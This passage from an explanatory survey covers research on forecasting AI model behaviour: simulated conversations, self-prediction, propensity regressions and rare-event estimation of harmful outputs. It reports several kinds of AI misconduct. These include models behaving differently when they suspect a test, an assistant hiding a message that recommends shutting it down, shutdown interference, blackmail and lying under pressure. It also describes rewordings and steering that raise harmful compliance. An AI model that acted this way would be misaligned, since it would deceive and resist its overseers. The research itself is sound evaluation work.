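An unrealistic copy can also make the model suspect a test and behave differently. To check for this, Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete conversations and asked whether each came from real use or from a test. It classified 5.4% of the real conversations and 5.1% of the simulated ones as tests. For every group of conventional tests, the figure was between 98.9% and 100%. These were often recognisable by their format, for example when the prompt looked like an exam question or asked for a file called "solution.py".

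The researchers also searched GPT-5.2's reasoning text for remarks about being tested for bad behaviour. Such remarks appeared in 0.018% of real conversations, but in 1.2% to 26.8% of the runs in two groups of tests designed to provoke bad behaviour. In simulated conversations, the rate was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real conversations.

These figures come from ordinary chats with one model, and a later result is less reassuring. OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its employees for its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). GPT-6 Astra's reasoning text showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original runs, which came from several models. The simulation was therefore less convincing to the newest model than one would want.

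Astra also behaved better than Sol in these simulated tasks, with 34 serious flags against 73. It may have done so only because it suspected a test. When OpenAI removed the tasks in which either model had shown signs of suspicion, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags, which is evidence against that explanation. But OpenAI could only remove tasks in which the models had written down their suspicions. It gives more weight to the finding that its judge model mistook the simulated run for the real one 42.6% of the time. The judge was GPT-5.6 Sol, though, and Astra may have noticed signs of a simulation that Sol missed.

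### What outsiders can do, and what the forecasts leave out

Independent auditors do not have OpenAI's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with 100,000 chats from WildChat, a public collection that users agreed to share in 2023 and 2024. Predictions from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for predictions from recent private data. They correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less 63.9% of the time, a little better than chance.

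Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended this to five models and found a correlation of 0.65 between the WildChat rates and the real ones. The old chats were least useful for predicting behaviour connected with tools and long tasks. Errors in six such categories were about 37 times as large as in the rest. Outsiders usually can't see a model's reasoning text either, but this made little difference for most categories. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviour from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. The exception was concealed uncertainty, where the error roughly tripled, presumably because a confident answer looks the same whether or not the model had doubts.

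Even the forecasts from private data cover only part of what OpenAI's models do. Apart from the separate work on coding agents, they leave out businesses that connect to the models directly, corporate accounts, conversations with attached files, and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. People who opt out may well ask about different things. The method also can't measure behaviour that occurs less often than about once in 200,000 messages.

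The researchers simulate only one reply per conversation, and the old model wrote all the earlier ones. The simulation therefore misses any way the new model would have changed the conversation before that reply. Williams and colleagues found no clear gain from simulating several turns in early experiments, but that result may not hold for long tasks, where a model's earlier actions affect the situations it faces later.

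The grading model can also hide errors in the forecast, because it grades both the simulated and the real replies. If it misses half of all lies in both, the forecast can match the measured rate perfectly while the true rate is twice as high. The 0.91 is therefore a correlation between the grader's flags on simulated replies and its flags on real ones. OpenAI validated its graders separately, but acknowledges in its report on GPT-5.6 that the grader for fabricated facts is less precise than the others. That category also had the most influence on the result of the preregistered test.

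### Testing the forecasters

Chan proposes "prediction evaluations" in *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, an essay for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. These would let a regulator measure how good a developer's forecasts usually are. The developer first submits a model with its test results. The regulator then prepares new tests of the same general kind but with a wider range of inputs, and describes them to the developer in detail. Without running the tests, the developer predicts whether the model will succeed at each task. Someone then runs the tests, and the regulator scores the predictions.

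If the developer does little better than guessing, the regulator has less reason to believe its claims about how the model will behave in even less familiar conditions. The regulator could then demand more tests, closer monitoring after release, or a delay. The number of tests matters, since a developer that guesses by coin flip on 20 tests will get 14 or more right about 6% of the time.

Chan's proposal would measure how well developers understand a model, which the OpenAI study did not. Williams and colleagues made their forecasts by running the new model on a sample of the situations it was about to face, which requires good data but no theory of why the model behaves as it does. Chan wants to forbid such test runs so that developers have to rely on their understanding of the model. This makes the exercise harder, but also more relevant to situations that nobody can sample in advance.

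Chan raises several practical objections. A developer that doubts its test results could run more tests instead of predicting anything. A regulator that punishes developers for underestimating danger would encourage them to exaggerate it. Perhaps everyone is about equally bad at such predictions, in which case scoring individual developers would reveal little. Chan suggests that developers start by running prediction evaluations on themselves, because little is at stake there and they have less reason to cheat.

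## Can a model's behaviour in new situations be predicted from its record or its own account?

OpenAI's simulation works because the company can run a new model on a large sample of conversations like those it is about to have. A forecaster needs other evidence for a situation that nobody can sample. In the Dutch contest on births, the most useful evidence was people's own answers about whether they intended to have a child. A language model can answer questions about its future conduct too, and asking takes almost no effort. A forecaster could also extrapolate from the model's record in other situations, or look at how other models behaved.

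### Fifteen ways to predict a model

*Strangers to Themselves*, by Phil Blandfort and Urja Pawar, compares these sources on nine behavioural tests. In one, a model answers multiple-choice exam questions, and the user then insists that a different option is right. For each exam subject, the researchers recorded how often the model abandoned a correct answer. They scored each prediction method by the correlation between its forecasts of these rates and the measured rates. A method can therefore score well even if all its forecasts are too low, but it scores zero if it gives the same forecast for every subject.

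Blandfort and Pawar tried 15 methods on six small or medium-sized models and on Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They tested the last three both with and without step-by-step reasoning, which made 12 entries in total. They tuned the methods on one part of the data, wrote down what they expected to find, and then scored everything once on a part they had set aside.

Even a perfect forecaster would not reach a correlation of 1, because the measured rates are noisy, and some are based on only 20 questions. If a share $\rho$ of the variance in the measured rates is real, the highest expected correlation is $\sqrt{\rho}$. The researchers estimated this noise ceiling for each model on each test and dropped model-test pairs where less than half of the variance was real. They also dropped nine pairs in which the model never misbehaved, because there was no variation to predict. These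 included Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 in a set of blackmail scenarios, so the contest is less informative about the best-behaved models.

| Source of the prediction | Mean correlation |
|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The same question about AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| The model's answer, given its own results in other situations | 0.19 |
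| An outside analyst's answer, given the same results | 0.28 |
| The model's answer, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The same question about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| What other models predict about themselves, given the exact questions | 0.35 |
| The model's behaviour in generated look-alike scenarios | 0.14 |
| Other models' average behaviour in the same situations | 0.53 |

### The model's own account

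The models' answers about themselves were almost useless when they had only a description to go on. One reason is that models flatly denied the behaviour. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, answered 0% for every subject when the researchers asked how often it would give in to the user. Showing a model the exact questions helped, but it helped just as much when the researchers asked about "capable AI agents in general" instead of about that model.

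Blandfort and Pawar tested whether a model's answers about itself draw on special information about itself. If so, the answers should fit its own behaviour better than other models' behaviour. The correlation was 0.27 with the model's own behaviour and 0.25 with other models' behaviour. The researchers conclude that the answers come from a rough theory of how AI assistants behave, probably learned from text about them.

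The word "you" did change the level of the answers. On tests where a high rate is bad, models put their own rate about 15 percentage points below the rate they gave for AI agents in general. Naming the misconduct in the question could also lower the forecast. When the question described the behaviour as picking a wrong answer that earned more points, one Gemini model's average forecast of how often it would do this fell from 75% to zero. A model's assurance that it would never do something is therefore weak evidence that it won't.

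Larger models were not detectably better at predicting their own behaviour, although the results don't rule out a modest advantage. Training helped only narrowly. Four models trained on records of their own behaviour predicted that behaviour better, but the training also changed how they behaved, so their predictions partly described their behaviour before training.

Questionnaires can look much more accurate if the model fills them in just before the test. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models about their attitudes and intentions towards a specific behaviour, then gave them a task that measured that behaviour. They ran each model 54 times per task, varying the random seed, the instructions and the version of the questionnaire, and checked whether answers and behaviour rose and fell together across runs.

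| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Giving in to others' opinions | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking in a card game | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 |

The correlations in the first column look reasonably high, given that people's intentions and behaviour correlate at about 0.47. But only two of the 11 models kept a clearly positive correlation overall when the task took place in a new conversation. For Qwen 235B, the correlation fell from 0.72 to −0.14.

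The questionnaire answers stayed fairly similar from one conversation to the next, but the behaviour changed, above all in the task about giving in to others. Kocielnik and colleagues attribute this to priming, in which a model tends to adopt whatever policy the questions describe while the questionnaire is still in the conversation. The questionnaire then acts partly as an instruction, and customers' conversations won't contain it. Running the questionnaire and the task in separate conversations is therefore the better test for forecasting behaviour after release.

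The negative correlation for implicit bias means that a model sorted words in a more stereotyped way in runs where it expressed a stronger intention to be unbiased. A forecaster could still use those answers by reversing them, but would need behavioural tests to discover that they need reversing. A model's answers to questions about broad personality traits, such as extraversion, did not predict its behaviour in either arrangement.

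These correlations compare runs of one model under different settings, while Blandfort and Pawar compare situations, so 0.53 for honesty and 0.04 for self-reports measure different skills.

### The model's record and other models' records

A model's record predicted its behaviour somewhat better than its own account did. When the researchers showed an outside analyst (Claude Sonnet 4) a model's results in some situations, the analyst's forecasts for the remaining situations correlated with the actual results at 0.28. The model's own forecasts from the same record correlated at only 0.19. The 0.28 figure is the study's closest measure of how well someone can extrapolate from a model's record to new situations, though these new situations came from the same test as the old ones.

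By far the best method used a base rate, the average rate at which other models had shown the behaviour in the same situation. It did not involve asking the model or looking at its record. Its forecasts were off by 18 percentage points on average, compared with 25 for self-reports, so the gap in accuracy is smaller than one would expect from the correlations.

| Test | Other models' average | Model's own forecast, exact questions | Look-alike scenarios |
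|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing wrong answers for points | 0.89 | 0.29 | −0.15 |
| Exam knowledge | 0.83 | 0.43 | 0.01 |
| Lying under pressure | 0.73 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Giving in to the user | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| Misusing tools under pressure | 0.46 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Handing a customer over to a human | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Demographic bias | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| Blackmail and similar acts | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.56 |
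| Breaking an airline's rules | −0.09 | 0.11 | −0.05 |

The average does well where the situation matters more than the model. An exam subject that is hard for one model is usually hard for the others. To estimate how much is left for knowledge of the individual model, Blandfort and Pawar compare the average's correlation, $r$, with the noise ceiling, $c$:

$$\text{model-specific share} = 1-\left(\frac{r}{c}\right)^2$$

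If the average reaches 0.6 and the ceiling is 0.9, then 56% of the real variation is specific to the model. The estimated model-specific share was about 4% for exam knowledge and 97% for breaking the airline's rules.

In the airline test, the model works as a customer-service agent under a policy of about 1,300 words, and a simulated customer pushes for something the policy forbids. Models differ in which requests they give in to, so their average doesn't describe any of them well. The final scoring used only seven situations, and the same method had scored 0.32 on the tuning data. The score of −0.09 therefore more likely means that the method gives little or no information than that models do the opposite of their peers.

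The average of other models is also available only for situations in which someone has tested other models. It is useful when the new model can't be tested yet, such as when a developer is still planning it. But using the average means assuming that the new model will behave like the rest, so it can't show that this one is unusually dangerous, and finding that out is one of the main reasons for testing it.

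### Look-alike scenarios

When testers can't use the real situation, they can invent similar ones. In the contest, one language model wrote scenarios from an abstract description, the model under test played through them, and a third model counted the misbehaviour. This method used the most resources, and its mean correlation was only 0.14.

It did much better on the blackmail scenarios, with a correlation of 0.56, and beat even the average of other models. Surprisingly, the correlation fell to 0.27 when the scenario writer could see the real test material. Blandfort and Pawar found that the writer then copied the format, an inbox full of emails, but rarely recreated the pressure that made models misbehave. When the writer had only the abstract description, it reduced each scenario to the decision that mattered.

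Seeing the real material had improved the look-alikes on the tuning data, and the researchers predicted that it would do so again, but it made no difference overall in the final scoring. It is evidently hard to know in advance which details of a situation a copy has to preserve. OpenAI avoided much of this problem by replaying real conversations, which already contain whatever details matter.

### Predicting what a model can do

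Forecasts are more accurate when they are about what a model can do. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) had a language model follow written guidelines to rate 16,108 test questions on 18 scales. Each scale measures one demand of a question, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of the social sciences, from 0 (none) to 5 and above.

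A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. Suppose a model's abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a new task demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The task's demand on the second scale is well above the model's ability, so the forecaster can predict that the model will probably fail and explain why.

Zhou and colleagues trained a separate predictor for each of 15 models, using the demand ratings, a rating of how hard each answer is to guess, and the model's past successes and failures. They measured accuracy by AUROC, the chance that the predictor gives a higher score to a random question the model got right than to a random question it got wrong. AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking.

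| Questions to predict | AUROC | Average gap between predicted and actual success rates |
|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 1 percentage point |
| Tasks left out of the training | 0.81 | 2 points |
| Whole benchmarks left out of the training | 0.75 | 4 points |

A language model trained on the text of the questions did equally well on familiar tasks but fell to 0.79 on new ones. Its predicted success rates were also further off, by about 7.5 points. The demand ratings seem to capture something that carries over to new tasks better than a question's wording does.

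We can roughly convert AUROC into the share of variance explained if we assume that the model gets half the questions right and that the predictor's scores for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width. An AUROC of 0.84 then corresponds to about 33%, and 0.75 to about 19%, the same as the best forecast of children's grades in the Fragile Families Challenge. Single successes and failures on an unfamiliar benchmark therefore remain hard to predict, even for ability and with thousands of earlier answers from the same model. Success rates are, as usual, much easier to predict. Zhou and colleagues expect better accuracy from training questions that cover more combinations of demands. If they are right, part of the present error is learning error.

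### From ability to inclination

A model may be able to write a convincing lie but never tell one. Voudouris and colleagues treat both abilities and inclinations as dispositions, meaning facts about what a system would do under given conditions. They distinguish the two by what makes the behaviour more or less likely. They identify an ability by how success changes as a task gets harder, and an inclination by how conduct changes with incentives, such as avoiding a user's disappointment at a refusal.

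They think ordinary test averages measure neither. In their comparison, someone measures the temperature of a cup of tea with eight makeshift indicators, including a piece of chocolate that may melt and a person who may flinch. If five of them react, the tea scores 62.5%. Hotter tea tends to score higher, but the score doesn't help predict how the tea would affect anything else. A percentage on a mathematics benchmark has the same weakness.

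Voudouris and colleagues argue that testers could measure models better without understanding their inner workings. Testers can find the level of difficulty at which a model starts to fail without knowing why it fails. They could also estimate what it would do in situations too dangerous to stage, much as engineers estimate a material's strength without breaking it. But such estimates require a scale that covers both harmless and dangerous tasks, and Voudouris and colleagues acknowledge that finding one is the main scientific challenge.

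Inclinations need a different kind of scale, because too much of a tendency can be as harmful as too little. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, give the example of a choice between \$10 for certain, a 50% chance of \$30 and a 1% chance of \$500. The average winnings are \$10, \$15 and \$5, so the middle option is best. A very cautious model takes the \$10, and a reckless one gambles on the \$500. Their formula therefore gives each question an acceptable range, from $b_l$ to $b_u$, for the strength $\theta$ of the tendency:

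$$P(\text{success}) = A\,\sigma\big(a(\theta-b_l)\big)\,\sigma\big(a(b_u-\theta)\big)$$

Here $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1, $a$ sets how sharp the edges of the range are, and $A$ scales the peak to 1. If $b_u$ is infinite, so that more is never worse, the formula becomes the standard one for ability.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues used prompts to push models from six families towards either end of four scales, such as caution about risk and readiness to answer without knowing. They report that tendencies estimated on one benchmark predicted behaviour on held-out tasks, and that tendencies and abilities together predicted it better than either alone. This shows that the method can detect a tendency created by a prompt. It is harder to tell whether an unprompted model has tendencies stable enough to carry over to new tasks, and the questionnaire results are a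 reason to doubt it.

The benefit of adding tendencies to the General Scales ratings also depends on the task. Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* that including readiness to answer without knowing helped on benchmarks where half the questions have no answer in the supplied text. On many other tasks, a given tendency is irrelevant. Their new battery covers 28 tendencies with 8,376 questions, each written to have a certain range of acceptable levels. A second language model identified the exact range for 30.5% of the questions and came within one level at both ends for 83.2%. This was a check on the questions, and the battery has not yet been shown to predict what any model will do.

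These studies mostly define success as choosing the best answer. A tendency that lowers a model's benchmark score may not reliably predict whether the model will deceive its operator.

### What makes misbehaviour more likely

*Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, studied misconduct more directly. In one of its 11 scenarios, an AI assistant picks out important messages for a chief executive, and one message recommends discontinuing the assistant. The researchers counted how often the assistant left that message out. They independently varied 12 features of each scenario, including the date and whether the AI had a stated goal, faced replacement, or would have its actions reviewed by humans. They collected 628,653 runs from 23 models.

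They then fitted a logistic regression, which gives the probability of misconduct as

$$P = \frac{1}{1+\exp\big(-b-c_1(F_1)-\dots-c_{12}(F_{12})\big)}$$

where $F_1$ to $F_{12}$ are the features, $c_1$ to $c_{12}$ are their effects and $b$ is a starting value. Each effect multiplies the odds, the ratio of misconduct to good conduct. Doubling the odds raises a rate of 1% to about 2%, but a rate of 33% to 50%.

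The largest effects came from giving the AI a goal, creating a conflict between that goal and what people wanted, and instructing the AI to avoid misconduct or to act independently. When a stated goal or a goal conflict had a clear effect on a model in a scenario, it increased misconduct 92% of the time. Threats to the AI had less consistent effects, and it mattered little whether the misconduct would achieve anything.

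This consistency suggests that a forecaster could often guess whether a goal conflict would make misconduct more or less likely in a new scenario. Guessing how often misconduct would occur is much harder. When Järviniemi and colleagues pool their data, the regression has a separate value of $b$ for every model in every scenario, and they can estimate it only by running that model in that scenario. Their main results are effect sizes and comparisons of how well the features explain the collected runs, so they don't establish how accurate the regression would be in a new scenario. The rates also don't show how often misconduct occurs in ordinary use, because the first versions of the scenarios typically produced none and the researchers changed them until some appeared.

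Järviniemi and colleagues concentrate on changes in the rate of a behaviour because a rate alone can fit several explanations. Suppose a new training method makes a model interfere with its own shutdown less often. The model may have become less inclined to preserve itself, or less inclined to interfere with any procedure that people have set up. Both explanations fit the record but lead to different forecasts for a threat that doesn't look like a shutdown. Comparing cases where interference would and wouldn't change the outcome could help separate the two explanations. But the researchers acknowledge that they did not manage to build and test an explicit account of how the models reach such decisions.

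## How can behaviour too rare to appear in tests be forecast?

Järviniemi and colleagues had to change their scenarios until some misconduct appeared, because a rate of zero left them nothing to compare. Developers often have the same problem with the behaviours they fear most, which may not occur in any test. Tests in which a behaviour never occurs still limit how high its rate can be, because a common behaviour would probably have appeared.

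Suppose a model passes 3,000 independent tests without a failure. If its true failure rate is $p$, the chance of such a record is $(1-p)^{3000}$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n} = \frac{3}{3{,}000} = 0.1\%$$

If users then send the model a billion prompts, a failure rate of 0.1% would mean a million failures. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but the tests can't rule out a million failures. The tester would need three billion clean tests to lower the bound to one in a billion.

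*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026), a paper on how often models reproduce their training text, points out that estimating a rare event's probability takes even more runs than seeing the event once. If an event has a probability of one in a billion, three billion runs give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. But Yang, Mittal and colleagues calculate in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) that estimating the probability with a standard error of 10% of its value takes about 100 billion runs.

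The bound also assumes that the tests are a random sample of what users will send. Results from 3,000 exam questions give no bound on the failure rate in long agent tasks. If the tester ran 30 prompts 100 times each, the 3,000 results may provide little more evidence than 30 independent tests, for which the bound is about 10%.

### How close did the model come?

A pass-or-fail record doesn't show how close each pass was to a failure. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five small models trained to refuse them. When the software always picked the most likely token, Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers drew 10,000 random answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. Qwen2.5 7B also scored 1.6% on the first test but only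 64% on the second, so the first test did not show the difference in safety between the two models.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) forecast what will happen at a larger scale from elicitation probabilities. A prompt's elicitation probability is the probability that it produces a certain behaviour. They measure this for each of, say, 1,000 test prompts, then use only the highest values, since most of the risk comes from those prompts. The more prompts users send, the higher the highest elicitation probability among them is likely to be. $Q(n)$ is the elicitation probability that only one prompt in $n$ exceeds, which is roughly the highest to expect among $n$ prompts.

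To extrapolate $Q(n)$, they convert each probability $p$ into a score, $\psi=-\log(-\log p)$. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, allows three shapes for the upper tail of such scores. Jones and colleagues assume the one called Gumbel, for which the logarithm of the share of prompts above a score falls in a straight line as the score rises. They fit the line's slope $a$ (a negative number) and intercept $b$ to the ten highest scores in the test. Then they extend the line to the larger $n$ and convert the score back into a probability:

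$$\log\frac{1}{n} = a\,\psi(n)+b \quad\Rightarrow\quad \psi(n) = -\frac{\log n + b}{a}, \qquad Q(n)=e^{-e^{-\psi(n)}}$$

Equivalently, $-\log Q(n)$ shrinks by the same factor each time $n$ grows tenfold. Suppose the line gives a worst probability of one in a million among 100 prompts and one in 10,000 among 1,000 prompts. As powers of ten, these are $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-4}$, so the exponent shrinks by a third with each tenfold increase in prompts.

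| Number of prompts | Exponent | Highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (tested) | −6 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 (tested) | −4 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | −2.67 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | −1.78 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | −1.19 | 6.5% |

In this example, a tester who tried each of the 1,000 prompts once would almost certainly see no failure. Yet the forecast is that a million prompts will probably include one that causes a failure about once in 15 attempts.

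### How good were the forecasts?

Jones and colleagues had a version of Claude write prompts asking how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 of these prompts to forecast the results for 10,000 to 90,000. They compared their method, which uses only the highest scores, with a simpler one that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The table gives average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was ten times too high or too low.

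| Outcome | Tail method | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a set probability | 0.8 | 3.3 to 4.0 |
| Chance of at least one bad answer (from 1,000 prompts) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50, but 72% of forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. In many of these misses, the forecast and actual probabilities were both tiny, since the average absolute error was below 0.02. When 900 test prompts were used to forecast for 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten. The tail method underestimated the probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve. This matters because an underestimate can make a dangerous model look safe.

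These tests mostly concerned the probability of one fixed sentence of instructions, which can be calculated from the token probabilities without sampling any answers. In a smaller test, the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a telltale word. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the best prompt would work more than half the time.

The researchers also forecast how likely a model was to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions under different standing instructions. Their average error was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for forecasts based on a bell curve. Developers most need a forecast when no instruction in the test has pushed the probability above one half. In those cases, the errors were 0.14 for the researchers' method and 0.18 for the bell curve.

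### When the line bends

Anthropic's public summary, *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, compares the method to measuring a lake's temperature at shallow depths to work out how cold it is further down. The comparison also suggests how the method can fail, because many lakes have a layer where the temperature drops suddenly. Suppose one prompt in 50,000 contains a phrase that always makes the model comply. A sample of 1,000 prompts has a 98% chance of containing none of these, in which case the phrase would not affect the ten highest scores, but a million user prompts would contain about 20.

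Even without such a jump, a line through ten points depends heavily on which prompts happened to be in the test. Jones and colleagues tested extrapolations over at most a factor of 1,000, while a popular model receives billions of prompts a day. They also drew the test prompts and the later prompts from the same source. Real attackers change their prompts when the old ones fail, and the researchers did not test how that affects a forecast.

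### Making rare answers common

To use this method, a tester needs the elicitation probabilities, which are themselves expensive to measure if they are small. Importance sampling, a standard statistical technique, makes this cheaper. The tester draws answers from an altered model that misbehaves more often, then corrects the count. If $p(y)$ is the original model's probability of answer $y$, $r(y)$ is the altered model's, and $h(y)$ is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, then

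$$\Pr(\text{harm}) = \sum_y p(y)\,h(y) = \sum_y r(y)\,\frac{p(y)}{r(y)}\,h(y)$$

The right-hand side is an average over the altered model's answers, with each harmful one weighted by $p(y)/r(y)$. Suppose only one possible answer is harmful, and the original model gives it with probability 0.0001 and the altered model with probability 0.2. Among 500 answers from the altered model, about 100 will be harmful. Each counts as $0.0001/0.2=0.0005$ of a harmful answer, so the estimate is $100\times0.0005/500=0.0001$, which matches the original model's probability. With 500 answers from the original model, the tester would have a 95% chance of seeing no harmful answers.

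The correction works only if the altered model misbehaves in all the ways the original does. Suppose half of the original's risk comes from a second harmful answer, which the altered model gives only once in a million times. A sample of 500 will almost certainly miss it, and the estimate will be half the true figure. In the rare sample that includes it, the answer gets a weight of 50 and pushes the estimate to about 0.1, a thousand times too high. Hardly any single estimate is correct, even though the average over all possible samples is. Yang and colleagues warn that the usual check for unstable weights can show no problem when a sample misses such an answer, because it covers only the answers in the sample.

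### Searching for inputs or modelling activations

A tester with internal access could also try to estimate the probability of a rare output without ever producing it. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compared this approach with importance sampling. The researchers gave small language models, with one, two or four layers, eight kinds of random token strings, such as Python code or Spanish words. The models always chose the most likely next token, so only the input was random. The researchers ran each model about four billion times to find target tokens that it produced between once in 100,000 and once in a billion inputs. Each estimation method could use only about 65,000 runs.

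The two importance sampling methods searched for inputs that made the model output the target token. One treated each position in the input separately and raised the probability of tokens that helped there. The other changed one token at a time in a random walk, so it could find combinations of tokens that helped.

The better of the two activation methods recorded the model's last activations for many ordinary inputs, split each set into two parts, and paired every first part with every second part. This turned 65,000 runs into about four billion artificial sets of activations, and the estimate was the share of these that would produce the target token. The method assumes that the two parts vary independently. The other method fitted a bell curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score.

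Both versions of importance sampling beat the pairing method. The bell-curve method came next, but was barely better than giving every token the same estimate. The version that changes positions separately worked best in the smaller models, and the random-walk version worked best in the larger ones, probably because larger models respond more to combinations of tokens.

This ranking depends partly on the scoring. Wu and Hilton's score is infinite when an estimate is zero, so they first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) objected that a real tester wouldn't know the true probabilities, and they repeated the comparison without the adjustment. Without it, importance sampling often gave zero for the rarest tokens because it had found no input that produced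 them. A new activation method, which moves towards the target token in stages, did best in the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with the pairing method in the two-layer model. But when the score penalised underestimates heavily, the pairing method did better than the new one because the pairing method tends to overestimate.

ARC had a theoretical reason to pursue activation methods even after importance sampling outperformed them. Importance sampling would fail on a program that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code for its input, because nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen code. But anyone can estimate the code's probability by treating the output as random. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, have since shown that such reasoning can work in simple networks. They calculated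 how activations are distributed in each layer from the weights, without running any inputs. For some networks, this took less than a hundredth of the computation that sampling needs for the same accuracy, and the advantage grew as events became rarer. But these networks had random weights, and nobody has yet shown that the method works on a trained language model.

### From single tokens to whole answers

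Developers worry more about harmful answers and actions than about single tokens, and in 2026 several groups worked on the harder problem of forecasting them. Angell and colleagues made their altered models less likely to refuse by adding a fixed vector to the activations. Their estimates matched those from 10,000 ordinary answers but required 10 to 20 times fewer samples. About 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities near one in 10,000.

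Yang and colleagues retrained a copy of the model until the rare event became common, while penalising the copy for drifting too far from the original. They mostly tested this method on events whose true probability they could measure, such as a certain word appearing in the output. A model computes that word's probability at every step, so even a run without the word helps to measure how likely it was. For such events with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, the method needed over 800 times less computation than plain sampling, even counting the retraining. The method depends on a smooth signal that guides the training towards the event, which is easy to write for a word but harder for sabotage.

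Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (2026), blended a model with a version of itself that no longer refuses. They measured how often the blends complied with harmful requests and extrapolated to the original model. The logarithm of the compliance rate fell almost linearly as the original model's share of the blend rose. The method identified which requests would succeed at least once in 100,000 attempts as well as plain sampling did, with up to 30 times fewer runs. It also beat importance sampling, though the test measured only how well each method sorted the requests, not how accurately it estimated their probabilities.

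In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model. At intervals, they shift sampling towards the half-written answers whose activations suggest the rare event is most likely to follow. The method still relies on sampling and uses activations only to guide it.

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, ICML 2026) presents a general framework, borrowed from statistical physics, for defining a rare event, estimating its probability and studying examples of it. The paper applies the framework to a tiny model that writes children's stories, to estimate how often its text is very hard to read. A program cuts a story at a random point, has the model write a new ending, and is more likely to keep the new version if it is harder to read. A later calculation corrects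 for this bias. Some of the strangest stories repeated the syllable "ru" dozens of times, although the model assigned such text a fairly high probability.

The conference page for *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* reports that 8 million generations were enough to study outputs expected once in a hundred trillion. No one can check that figure by plain sampling, and some of the estimates for the rarest outputs changed by nearly 100% when the researchers doubled the run length. Yang and colleagues tried the same approach on events with known probabilities and found none rarer than about one in 100,000. But the approach needs only the model's outputs, so outsiders could use it too.

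| Method | Rarest events tested | Access needed | Reported saving over plain sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues | Harmful answers, about 1 in 10,000 | Weights | 10 to 20 times fewer samples |
| Pernice and Aranguri | Harmful answers, about 1 in 100,000 | Token scores of two models | Up to 30 times fewer runs |
| Yang and colleagues | Chosen words, 1 in a billion | Weights | Over 800 times less computation |

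### Rare draws and unfamiliar inputs

All these methods reduce learning error, because the model's weights and sampling rules already determine the probability of each answer to a given prompt. They also determine the average risk over a known distribution of prompts, and a tester can draw as many prompts from that distribution as needed.

An accurate estimate for one prompt may not apply even to a close paraphrase. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each harmful request 25 times, without trying to trick the model being tested. With the original wording of a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated probability that the model Phi-4 would give a harmful answer was about one in a million. With the most effective rewording, it was 19%.

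They then used 30% of the reworded requests to forecast the highest risk among the other 70%, and the forecasts were accurate. But they split the requests at random, so versions of the same question were almost certainly in both groups. The result is therefore stronger evidence for forecasts about new wordings of familiar questions than for forecasts about new questions.

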